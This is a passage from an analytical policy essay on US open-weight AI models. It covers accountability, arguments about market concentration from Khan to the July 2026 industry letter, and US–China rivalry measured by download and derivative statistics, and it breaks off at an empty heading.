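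How much open weights help accountability seems to depend on how a model is used. A bank that fine-tunes an open model, for example, does not have to publish its own version. Auditors could test the original thoroughly, find it fair, and still know little about who gets a loan. To learn that, they would need access to the bank's system or its decisions, which is why NTIA's recommendation on audits mattered more for accountability than the release of weights did.

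Defenders of open weights can reply that partial access is much better than none. An auditor with a downloaded copy needs no permission, works on a known version and cannot lose access halfway through. That removes most of the obstacles that Tan and colleagues describe for people who test closed models. The argument is convincing for inspection and for much research. But access to the weights does not help anyone find out what went into the model, and it gives nobody the power to make a developer fix a fault.

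Ai2 also publishes its data and methods. This meets the objection about reproducibility, but few commercial developers have followed, and some of their reasons are legitimate. Training data can contain copyrighted text and personal information, and publishing all of it could violate people's privacy. Smith and colleagues describe the dispute as unresolved. Some people regard training data as the equivalent of source code, while others point to privacy, licensing and consent. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is a compromise that requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the data but not the data themselves.

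The Energy Department has taken a middle position. It wants the models in its initiative to have "transparent provenance", meaning a clear account of where they and their data came from, but each contributor specifies how others may handle its material. Outside scientists may therefore learn which collections went into Genesis-Science-1 without being able to read them all. That could rule out a study like Yuan He's, which would need the text itself.

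## Competition and the concentration of power

The concentration argument holds that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI. Although open weights cannot force a developer to fix a fault, they may weaken its hold over customers by giving them alternatives. Federal officials made the argument prominently in July 2024, but the Action Plan left it out a year later. It returned in July 2026, and by then several of the companies it had originally targeted were making it themselves.

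### The case in July 2024

The argument has three premises: a few companies control advanced AI, published weights let others compete with them, and the competition spreads the gains from AI more widely.

NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the 2024 report, bases the claim about control on the economics of information goods, such as books and television shows. A car maker has to buy steel for every car, but an AI developer spends heavily on training before it has any customers and can then copy the model at little cost. NTIA cited an estimate of $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. A company with 100 million users could recover that cost by charging each of them $1, while a rival with one million users would have to charge $100 each for a model of the same quality. The larger company can undercut the smaller one or spend more on its next model. NTIA warned that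 such markets may tend towards monopoly or oligopoly.

Start-ups that use published weights avoid the cost of training a model, and NTIA thought this could decentralise the market for products built on AI models. It also hoped that a wider choice of models would counter "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products depend on one or two models and share their flaws. For example, if every large bank screened applicants with the same model, they would all turn away the same people.

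Lina Khan made the case more forcefully five days before NTIA published its report. She chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a speech to founders at the start-up investor Y Combinator, she said that open weights could free start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". A start-up using them would be less exposed if a model's owner suddenly raised the price of access. Investors could also fund new applications instead of yet another model.

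FTC staff had published a blog post that summer listing innovation, competition, consumer choice and lower costs among the benefits of open weights, as Jung noted in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*. NTIA's chapter quotes the same passage, so the two agencies were making much the same case.

Khan attached conditions, warning about "open-first, closed-later" strategies, in which a company uses openness to attract developers, grows until they depend on it, and then closes the system. The FTC had accused Meta of something similar, alleging that Facebook let outsiders build apps for its platform and later restricted those that challenged it. A company could also release a model's weights under a licence that stops anyone from using them to compete seriously.

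Khan called openness "just one way" to help start-ups. She also listed a ban on noncompete clauses (which stop employees from moving to a rival), an inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and a lawsuit to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm. Her version of the argument supported both leaving open models alone and taking action against large companies.

NTIA claimed more in the summary of its report than its evidence supported. It wrote there, without qualification, that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". But in the body of the report, it found that open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry", because few organisations could afford the computing power to compete there. It expected more competition mainly among the products that companies build on top of models.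 It also warned that open weights could create a "perception of more competition" while a few companies kept control of most of the computing power and skilled staff.

### What Trump's officials kept in 2025

The Action Plan's passage on open models, in AGORA's copy, keeps only the point that start-ups can avoid depending on a closed provider. A customer can depend on one provider even in a market with dozens, and the passage does not suggest that providers are too few or too powerful.

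The Plan orders a review of the FTC's Biden-era investigations and of all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, which the agency should seek to change where appropriate. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) identified Microsoft as a likely beneficiary in its headline. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) treated the instruction as critical to how the FTC now enforces the law on AI.

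The review is weak evidence that the administration had dropped the concentration argument, because the instruction covers any "theories of liability" that burden AI innovation, not only Khan's views on competition. The FTC also pursues companies that mislead consumers, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman under Trump, used a consumer protection example when he described the change at a forum in August 2026, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He said that the previous FTC had targeted AI products merely because someone could use them illegally, whereas his went after false claims.

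There is better evidence that part of the administration still believed the competition argument. In a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, quoted the Plan's sentence about start-ups and went further, saying that the ability to build on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry". Like Khan, she was wary of openness that leaves one company in control. She said a model was not truly open if only one vendor maintained it and imposed restrictions on its users.

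Slater also supported the argument with a reason more likely to appeal to conservatives. She argued that a developer's choices in a foundation model carry over into the many products built on it, so a few developers could impose their political preferences on much of what people read. She thought this might give them more control over speech than social media platforms already had, and that competition between AI systems with different approaches was the best protection. NTIA had described nearly the same mechanism when discussing monoculture, but its concern was harm to communities that a model excluded or ranked lower.

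Slater was more hostile to regulation than Khan, comparing it to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel. She argued that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one, and that many large companies lobby for such rules. She cited JD Vance, who had suggested in Paris in February 2025 that established companies might ask for safety regulation to protect themselves. She also did not want the government to protect large American companies from Chinese competition. In another speech that month, she warned against backing monopolies in the name of national security, according to Mintz's *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater's Keynote Address* (2025).

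Slater lost her job in February 2026. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) attributed her departure to repeated defeats by senior officials who wanted lighter enforcement, most recently over settlement talks with the ticketing company Live Nation. Omeed Assefi became acting head of the division, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster*. Open models do not seem to have been part of the dispute, but the division lost the official who had done most to connect them with antitrust enforcement.

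### Sacks and the "duopoly"

The argument returned when the government began considering restrictions on open models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Some officials then revived plans to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

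David Sacks, who had signed the Action Plan, was by then an outside adviser to the White House. He wrote on X that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He called on the rest of Silicon Valley to take a public position.

The claim that two companies receive most of the revenue is plausible but hard to confirm. Mozilla's figures, which put open models at about a third of usage and 4% of revenue, show that closed developers receive nearly all the money, but not that two of them receive most of it. In August, Ferguson called the competition between developers "pretty ferocious", Broadband Breakfast reported. He pointed to almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and declined to say whether four or five major labs were enough.

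Sacks and Ferguson could both be right about the facts, since companies can release models constantly while two of them collect most of the revenue. But they disagree about whether the market has a problem, and Ferguson, who enforces competition law, does not seem to share the premise of Sacks's warning.

There is less evidence that the leading labs want their open rivals removed. One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, those labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. In public, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supports a ban. OpenAI signed an industry letter against restrictions within days of Sacks's post. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign, but he wrote that he opposed a ban, which he considered protectionist and ineffective (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

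A more modest version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because a lab can benefit from regulation without asking for a ban. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* that Anthropic has proposed a federal regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, to screen advanced models before release. Screening would be a small expense for a company with large revenues and a much larger one for a start-up that gives its weights away. This would harm competition, but it does not prove bad motives, because a rule against a genuine danger could have the same effect. Regulation also does not always favour the leading labs. In June 2026 export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market for nearly three weeks.

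### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, posted on X for the first time to oppose a ban. He shared the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", whose signatories already included Meta, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity. Microsoft put the letter on its own website with a longer list of names. According to Axios, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading lab that had declined. Microsoft's copy now has more than 270 names.

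Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. Nvidia appointed its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent successor.

All three premises of the 2024 argument reappear in the letter. The signatories wrote that relying on a small number of closed models leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Open weights, in their view, create rivalry between model developers and also between suppliers of chips, cloud computing, applications and services. That rivalry lowers costs and keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". (They also argued that openness improves safety, which Amodei disputed.)

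They made several requests of policymakers:

- expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas;
- consider how strong applications can spread the use of AI across the economy;
- deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted measures, without broad limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

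The request for computing power overlaps with the Action Plan's earlier proposals. The signatories did not ask for antitrust enforcement, which was central to Khan's version. For example, they did not ask the government to examine mergers or to stop cloud companies from favouring their own models. This is unsurprising, since the signatories include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which NTIA had named as the companies that dominate cloud computing.

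The letter doesn't mention China either, although a possible ban on Chinese models prompted it. This omission was easy because the letter argued from competition, and if more rivals mean lower prices, a Chinese model helps American customers whether or not anyone trusts the company behind it. Michele Catasta, head of AI at the software company Replit, which signed the letter, was more direct, telling Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought the industry would welcome.

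Forlini doubted that the signatories' motives were as public-spirited as their language. When two products work together, making one of them cheaper usually increases demand for the other. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so free models should bring it more customers. Nvidia may need those customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. Replit sells a service that uses other companies' models and would benefit from cheaper ones. Several other signatories would benefit too, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which host open models.

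OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since it competes with these models. Forlini suggested that the company might fear a government that decides which models anyone can offer. OpenAI already had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

The signatories' interests do not make the argument wrong. Customers who want lower prices are a normal part of a competitive market, and Catasta's remark is what one would expect if open models do restrain the closed labs. Those interests are more useful for explaining what the signatories left out. A company that sells computing power has good reason to complain about concentration among model developers but little reason to mention it in chips or cloud services.

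### How the target changed

In two years the concentration argument acquired new opponents and lost most of its proposed remedies.

| Speaker | Whose power is the problem | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, July 2024 | Dominant technology companies, closed developers and cloud gatekeepers | Enforce antitrust law and keep open models available |
| Slater, September 2025 | Monopolists, and developers who could impose political views | Enforce antitrust law and avoid early regulation |
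| Sacks, in Axios, July 2026 | The leading closed labs | Refuse to remove their open rivals |
| Signatories on Microsoft's site, July 2026 | A few providers of closed models | Avoid restrictions, widen access to computing and shared data |
| Ferguson, in Broadband Breakfast, August 2026 | Possible monopolies in chips, energy and construction | Police mergers and abuses in the supply chain |

Part of the change reflects the market. Axios reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, so treating an AI lab as a powerful incumbent no longer seems odd. The rest comes from a different threat. Khan feared that large companies would use their market power to shut out start-ups, and she wanted the government to intervene. In 2026 the immediate danger to open models was the government itself, and the argument became a reason for officials to hold back. This suited Meta, whose conduct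 Khan had used as a warning, and Y Combinator, which had hosted her speech, and both signed the letter.

The argument counts as revived because its wording is back and a current campaign relies on its old premises. But the revival happened mostly outside government. Sacks was an outside adviser when he made his accusation, the letter came from industry, and the FTC chairman sees more danger further up the supply chain.

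### Who gains when the weights are free

By 2026 anyone could download a model close to the best that American companies sold, so NTIA was partly wrong to predict that open weights would barely affect the most advanced models. Ferguson also thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. Still, the new competitors at the top were mostly well-funded Chinese developers, not the academics and small businesses that NTIA had hoped to help. NTIA's point about computing power still applies to those two groups.

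A small company that stops paying a closed lab and moves to a large open model gets the weights for free, but it has to rent or buy enough chips to run them. Some of the money that went to the lab now goes to a cloud provider and, through it, to a chip maker. Civil liberties groups led by the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out in comments to NTIA that nothing requires the large cloud companies to host open models, and that these companies could make rivals' models harder or more expensive to use than their own.

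So far the hosting market looks more competitive than that warning implied. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from October 2026, points out that specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks AI compete on price with Amazon and Microsoft to host the same weights. This supports the argument that open weights reduce the concentration of power, but competition among hosts does much less to reduce concentration in chips. Nvidia would probably not have led the campaign if it had expected open weights to weaken its dominance of the chip market.

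Distribution of open models has become more concentrated since 2024. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main library of open models, gave a leading chip maker control of the site where many developers look for models. Nvidia cannot cut off access to a popular model, because users can copy the weights to another site, but it could influence which models developers find first and which chips those models run on most easily. NTIA had warned in 2024 that a few companies owning several layers of the industry could create bottlenecks.

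Open weights also cannot remove the advantage of having more data, so a start-up with a free model but no comparable data would still be at a disadvantage. Slater described how Google's dominance in search brought it more queries, which improved its results and attracted more users. In September 2025 a federal judge in an antitrust case ordered Google to share some of this data with qualified competitors, including AI companies, so that it could not extend its dominance to generative AI.

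Open models can also produce a monoculture, as NTIA recognised. Developers who want a model they can run themselves increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, according to the Manhattan Institute. This dependence is milder than relying on a closed service, because the models' makers cannot withdraw the copies people already have or charge more for running them. But thousands of products may share the same weaknesses, and their developers would all have to find another model to build on if the next version stayed private.

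The premise that competition will spread the gains has the least evidence. Khan cited Linux, the free operating system, as proof that openness creates opportunities, and it has helped many companies get started. But NTIA observed that today's dominant technology companies rose during the same era of open-source software. Established companies also strengthened their own position by releasing free software. With open weights, more companies could likewise sell AI products while most of the profit goes to those that own the computing power.

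### Antitrust relief in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, has proposed a way to get more competition from the closed labs. Those labs want Congress to grant them an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Without it, labs that coordinate their defences risk being accused of collusion.

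Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, writing for the Manhattan Institute, would grant this protection only to labs that release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version has passed an independent evaluation of its risks. They argue that developers cannot plan around American open releases, which are voluntary and irregular, and so choose Chinese models instead. The leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

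A fixed schedule would address Khan's worry about companies that open one model to attract users and then close the next. It would also use something the labs want as leverage instead of forcing them to publish. Her concern about licences would remain, since a lab could meet its deadlines with a model whose terms prevented serious competition. Much would also depend on how far the released versions trailed the labs' best models, because a release that came too late would do little for customers who could already download something better from China.

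The safe harbour could itself harm competition, because it would let the most powerful labs work together. Joint action against theft is easy to defend, but action against distillation could also hurt smaller developers who use the technique legitimately, whom the signatories of the July letter had asked the government to protect. A lab could also decline the bargain and keep its models closed.

Gupta, Fuller and Speer do not expect their plan to end concentration at the frontier. They want a wider range of American models below the frontier, which is close to what NTIA, in its chapter, thought open weights could realistically achieve. Start-ups would get better models to build on, but they would still have to buy computing power from companies with no obligations under the deal.

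## Rivalry with China as a reason for open models

In July 2024, before the change of administration, NTIA argued that American open models help the United States compete with China, but warned that the same models could also help China. The Action Plan repeated the argument a year later without the warning. Between the two publications, DeepSeek released an open model that came close to the best American ones, and many people in Washington began to worry less about what China might take from American models and more about who would use Chinese ones.

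### The argument before 2025

NTIA's chapter on geopolitics refers to "countries of concern", of which China mattered most for AI. A company in such a country could download an American model instead of paying to train its own, and spend the savings on products or research. It could also learn from the model's design. NTIA noted that leading labs had already used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build similarly capable models.

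The most serious worry was that open weights could undermine US export controls on chips. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, partly to slow the training of advanced models there. With published weights, a Chinese lab could get an already trained model without the chips needed to train it. China's armed forces could then run the model on their own machines without the American developer noticing.

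Critics of open release often used Meta's Llama as their example. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it in China. Meta replied that the model was outdated and mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI.

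The same NTIA chapter sets out the case for publishing. Foreign governments and companies that can get a good American model for free may decide not to build their own, and a "global technology ecosystem" may then form around American models instead of a competitor's. Developing countries might use models from countries of concern "less, if at all". Wide use of American models would also help the United States set international norms for AI. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as active supporters of open models, and thought working with them would strengthen existing alliances.

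NTIA did not determine whether the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, and it described the added risk to military and intelligence research as unknown. OpenAI had told the agency that it caught state-affiliated hackers using ChatGPT, which it could do because the model was closed. NTIA noted that the episode also weakened the argument for closed models, because it suggested that adversaries would use them anyway.

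Advocates of openness were already arguing that if the United States held back, China would dominate the field. A week before NTIA published its report, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that closing American models would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage without keeping the models from China, whose spies could steal the files.

By the end of Biden's term, his officials had largely accepted this view, at least for the time being. In January 2025, a week before the inauguration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The department exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of publishing them currently outweighed the risks. The Biden administration had therefore already decided to leave open weights out of export controls when the Trump administration abandoned the rule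 in May.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. On mathematics and coding tests it scored close to OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind. R1's licence allowed commercial use. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers.

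Most of the excitement was about a cost of $5.6 million, a figure from DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3, the model from which it built R1. This was the estimated cost of renting the chips for V3's final training run, at about 2.8 million chip-hours and $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the paper that the estimate excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, data and the price of buying the chips. The company later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, again for computing alone. People who compared $5.6 million with an American lab's whole budget were comparing different things, though the run was still cheap for a model of that quality.

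On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales, but they changed their minds fairly quickly, and by July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion. The political effect lasted longer. On the day of the crash, President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

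Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, that R1 was a sign that Chinese labs could approach the frontier despite American export controls. That is true, but R1 is weak evidence about how well the later controls work. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the first round of controls (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Washington banned exports of the H800 to China only in October 2023.

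R1 weakened the leakage argument, which relied on the assumption that China was behind and would catch up by copying. NTIA had written in 2024 that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. After R1, a Chinese lab had less to gain from the typical American open release. Restricting such releases also had a greater downside, because a developer in Brazil or Texas who could not get an American model could now download a Chinese one that was at least as good.

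But DeepSeek's smaller models were also an example of what the critics had feared, because a Chinese company had taken Meta's weights and improved them. DeepSeek then published the result, so Americans could use it too, which the critics had not generally expected.

The episode changed Chinese companies' behaviour too. The search company Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* reports that leading Chinese firms increasingly saw openness as a long-term strategy rather than a short-term tactic.

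American policy may have encouraged this, and so helped to create the competition that the Action Plan set out to win. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied software projects related to language models, as a first step to working on them, around the dates of major US policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 a week per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones, and the difference was greatest around the export controls on computing power. A company that fears losing access to foreign chips and services has good reason to prefer models it can run and alter itself. However, the study cannot prove that the controls caused the change, and Chinese government plans had promoted open-source software well before R1.

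### The argument in the Action Plan

The Plan makes its geopolitical case for open models in three sentences. It says, in AGORA's copy, that America needs "leading open models founded on American values". Open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research worldwide", and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". The Plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with comments from its researchers, makes the same link for AI in general, saying that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and collect the economic and military benefits.

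For this to be a reason to encourage American releases, four things have to be true:

- open models can become global standards;
- a country gains influence when its models are the standard;
- American releases can win enough users to do this;
- the United States gains more from them than its rivals do.

The Plan asserts the first two and assumes the third. It does not discuss the fourth, which some officials doubted. Semafor reported that members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

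NTIA had already made the first three claims in some form. In 2024, though, American open models were in the lead, and the aim was to keep other countries using them. By July 2025 they had lost the lead, and the aim was to regain it.

### How many people use each country's models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed count of downloads. It tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026 and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. In March 2025, American models had 177 million total downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July, at about the time the White House published the Plan. By March 2026, the totals were 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models.

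Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request to the server for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a bank that copies a model once and uses it for a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads.

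The Chinese download total also depends heavily on one company. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, and without them China would have had about 210 million, less than a third of the American figure. Qwen does best among small models, which are cheap to run and easy to fine-tune. DeepSeek leads among the largest, with 47% of downloads.

Lambert has also campaigned for more American open models, and these findings help his case. But other measures show a similar pattern. One is the number of derivatives, which are models that people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. Derivatives are probably a better sign of influence than downloads, because someone has chosen the model as a base for further work. Another is the number of tokens that pass through the OpenRouter gateway. Hugging Face has published a broader count of downloads that includes models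 for images, sound and other purposes. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at which models scientists use in their papers.

| Measure | Source | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of language models, total to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 56% |
| New derivatives of those models, February 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 70% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, ten most-used open models, January 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 73% |
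| Downloads of all kinds of model, year to March 2026 | Hugging Face | 41% |
| Open-weight choices in papers that use one family of models | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | 60.5% |

Hugging Face's figure is the lowest partly because a large share of all downloads goes to models by individuals and groups with no clear home country. Even so, China had the largest share of any country.

Alibaba gives a much higher figure, telling Fortune (2026) in August 2026 that its models had passed three billion downloads in six months. That would be about 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted in February, when a new Qwen release had already raised the number. Alibaba may be including other websites or kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out. It would be a mistake to compare its total with the 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta that Fortune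 took from Hugging Face's 2026 data.

The Plan's prediction about academic research has come true, though not in the way the administration hoped. Among 2026 papers that used several families of models, 87% included an open-weight family and 62% included China's Qwen. Many of those papers were comparing models, so the researchers may not have preferred Qwen, but they thought a comparison without it would be incomplete, which is close to what people usually mean by a standard.

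The evidence from business is more mixed. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models freely in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models. Interconnects reported in July 2025 that larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models than start-ups were.

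Quality explains part of the Chinese lead. On Arena, a site where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model, DeepSeek V3, passed the best American one in December 2024, a month before R1 and the change of president. The lead in quality has been much smaller than the lead in use. Lambert and Brand would expect this, since most people who can choose freely pick the best model available.

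American companies are still ahead if closed models count, but they mostly do not publish the weights of their best models. Mozilla, using an index from the research group Epoch AI, reported that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. A later Hugging Face report put the gap at two to five months, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

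### What influence a standard brings

Countries and companies gain from technical standards when other people find it hard to switch away from them. A phone maker that builds on Android, for example, depends on Google for updates and the app store. Open weights give their developer much less control over users, because users keep their copies and can move to a better model when one appears.

Developers of open models can lose a lead quickly. Meta's Llama handled 37% of the tokens that went to OpenRouter's leading open models in January 2025, but had dropped out of that group by August. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model typically peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks. Users who fine-tune a model seem more likely to stay with it. Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives over the following year, even though neither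 company released many models in that time.

A widely used model can also spread its developer's methods. According to Luong, R1 helped popularise two techniques that are now standard in leading models: visible step-by-step reasoning and mixture of experts, a design that needs less computing because it uses only the relevant parts of a large model for each piece of text. DeepSeek did not invent mixture of experts, but it showed many other developers that the design worked at scale. This influence is real, but it gives the Chinese government no obvious power over anyone.

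Hardware may matter more. Hugging Face reported that Chinese developers have begun to release models with support for Chinese chips. If engineers around the world get used to models that run well on those chips, Chinese chip makers could sell more easily abroad. American companies are using the same strategy. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, and tuned many of them for their own chips.

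Luong thinks American companies risk losing the global user base and the ability to set technical standards. Her main concern, though, is that cheap open models help Chinese factories, warehouses and robot makers adopt AI, and that using the models produces specialised data that can improve the next ones. If she is right, winning more users for American models abroad would do little to address this, because the data come from China's own industry. The United States would need to use AI more widely in its own factories.

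The argument also has a problem with allies. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objected that the Plan treats the rest of the world as a market for American technology. The Plan calls for export packages that combine American hardware, models, software and standards, which the British think tank saw as a way to make partners dependent. Open weights reduce that dependence because a government can run and alter the model on its own machines, and many governments want them for this reason. But the country of origin can expect less influence in return as its model gives users more independence.

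NTIA thought that good American models might persuade other countries not to build their own. In 2025, however, South Korea chose five national champions to build its own models, and three Korean models were among the most popular on Hugging Face in February 2026. South Korea is still working with the United States. In March 2026 it announced a data-centre partnership with the American start-up Reflection AI, which will bring Reflection's open models to the country. This looks more like the cooperation between allies that NTIA described than the dominance of a single standard.

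### American releases since August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, two weeks after the Action Plan. Its two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The Plan cannot have prompted this, because OpenAI had announced in the spring that it would release an open model. R1 is a more likely cause. A few days after Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

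People took up gpt-oss quickly. Because small models always get more downloads, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 puts a model in the top ten for its size. The larger gpt-oss model scored about 19 after a week and 20 after six months. By late May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model in its size class. The smaller one had 68.3 million and was also the most downloaded in its class.

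Nvidia had a similar success with Nemotron 3 Super, which scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. Several well-regarded Chinese models did much worse. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, never reached 1 in the period Lambert and Brand followed. So an American company can win users with a good model without matching the Chinese leaders' total output.

The totals hardly moved, however. Models from the newer American developers, mainly Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM, had about 56 million downloads by March 2026, compared with 942 million for Qwen. China's share of new derivatives was 70% six months after gpt-oss appeared. Researchers seem to have taken little notice of gpt-oss, which appears in 0.7% of the papers in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, compared with 1.9% for Gemma. Gpt-oss had been available for much less time than Gemma, and papers take months to write, so its share may rise.

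Larger American models followed in 2026, including Arcee AI's Trinity-Large, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion parameters) and Inkling (952 billion), from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, but they remained exceptions. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("Over the past seven months, American open models 'copied homework' from China"), published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in 2026, summarised a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of the year. In five of those months, the largest original American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The largest Chinese one had at least 754 billion every month and as many as 2.78 trillion. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, such as fine-tuned versions or copies converted to run on particular chips.

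Model size shows how few American companies were willing to pay for a large training run and then give away the result, though it is a crude measure because small models get most of the downloads. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, complained in August that American labs were building in silos.

There was no sign of a reversal by the end of the year. Ifeng wrote that Chinese models held most of the top places in the popularity ranking in Hugging Face's autumn report. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August, gained likes faster than any earlier model on the site. Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, up from about 113,000 in March if Hugging Face counted them the same way both times.

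Alibaba's advantage seems to come from regular releases in many sizes. A developer who needs a model for a phone today and a server next month can stay with Qwen. OpenAI published two sizes and did well with each, but left most other sizes to Alibaba. The third claim in the Plan's argument is therefore correct for individual models but unproven for the country as a whole. Federal encouragement has not been enough to get the richest American labs to release open models regularly.

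### What China gains from American weights

In 2024, the fear was that leakage would give China models better than any it could download elsewhere. By 2026, few American open models were better than the alternatives. A Chinese lab that already has Moonshot's Kimi K3 learns little from an American release that performs worse. Chinese developers still use American open models extensively, as Jin and colleagues found, but they now have good alternatives at home. American developers also benefit from using Chinese models.

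The fear still makes sense for the models that American companies keep closed. A four-month lead is short but worth something, and a lab that published its best model would give that lead away. The Plan does not distinguish between publishing a model that rivals have already matched and one that they have not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not want to give away the models that earn most of their money, so the government has never had to decide whether it would welcome such a release.

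China's access to chips also limits what it can do with American weights. Downloading a model saves the cost of training it but not the cost of running it, which is high for a large model with many users. The Plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, which can still restrict how widely China uses a model after its weights are public. Export controls and open weights are therefore more compatible than they seem. The controls do less against uses that need few chips. For example, one military unit with a modest cluster could run a capable model for analysis or planning.

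Nobody outside government seems to have measured how much American weights have helped China militarily, and NTIA's description of that risk as unknown is still accurate. Commercially, the fourth claim is easier to defend now than it was in 2024, mainly because China has less to gain from American releases. That is an odd basis for a policy of leadership, because if American companies regained a clear lead in open models, as the Plan wants, each release would again give Chinese labs something they lacked.

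### Race language and regulation

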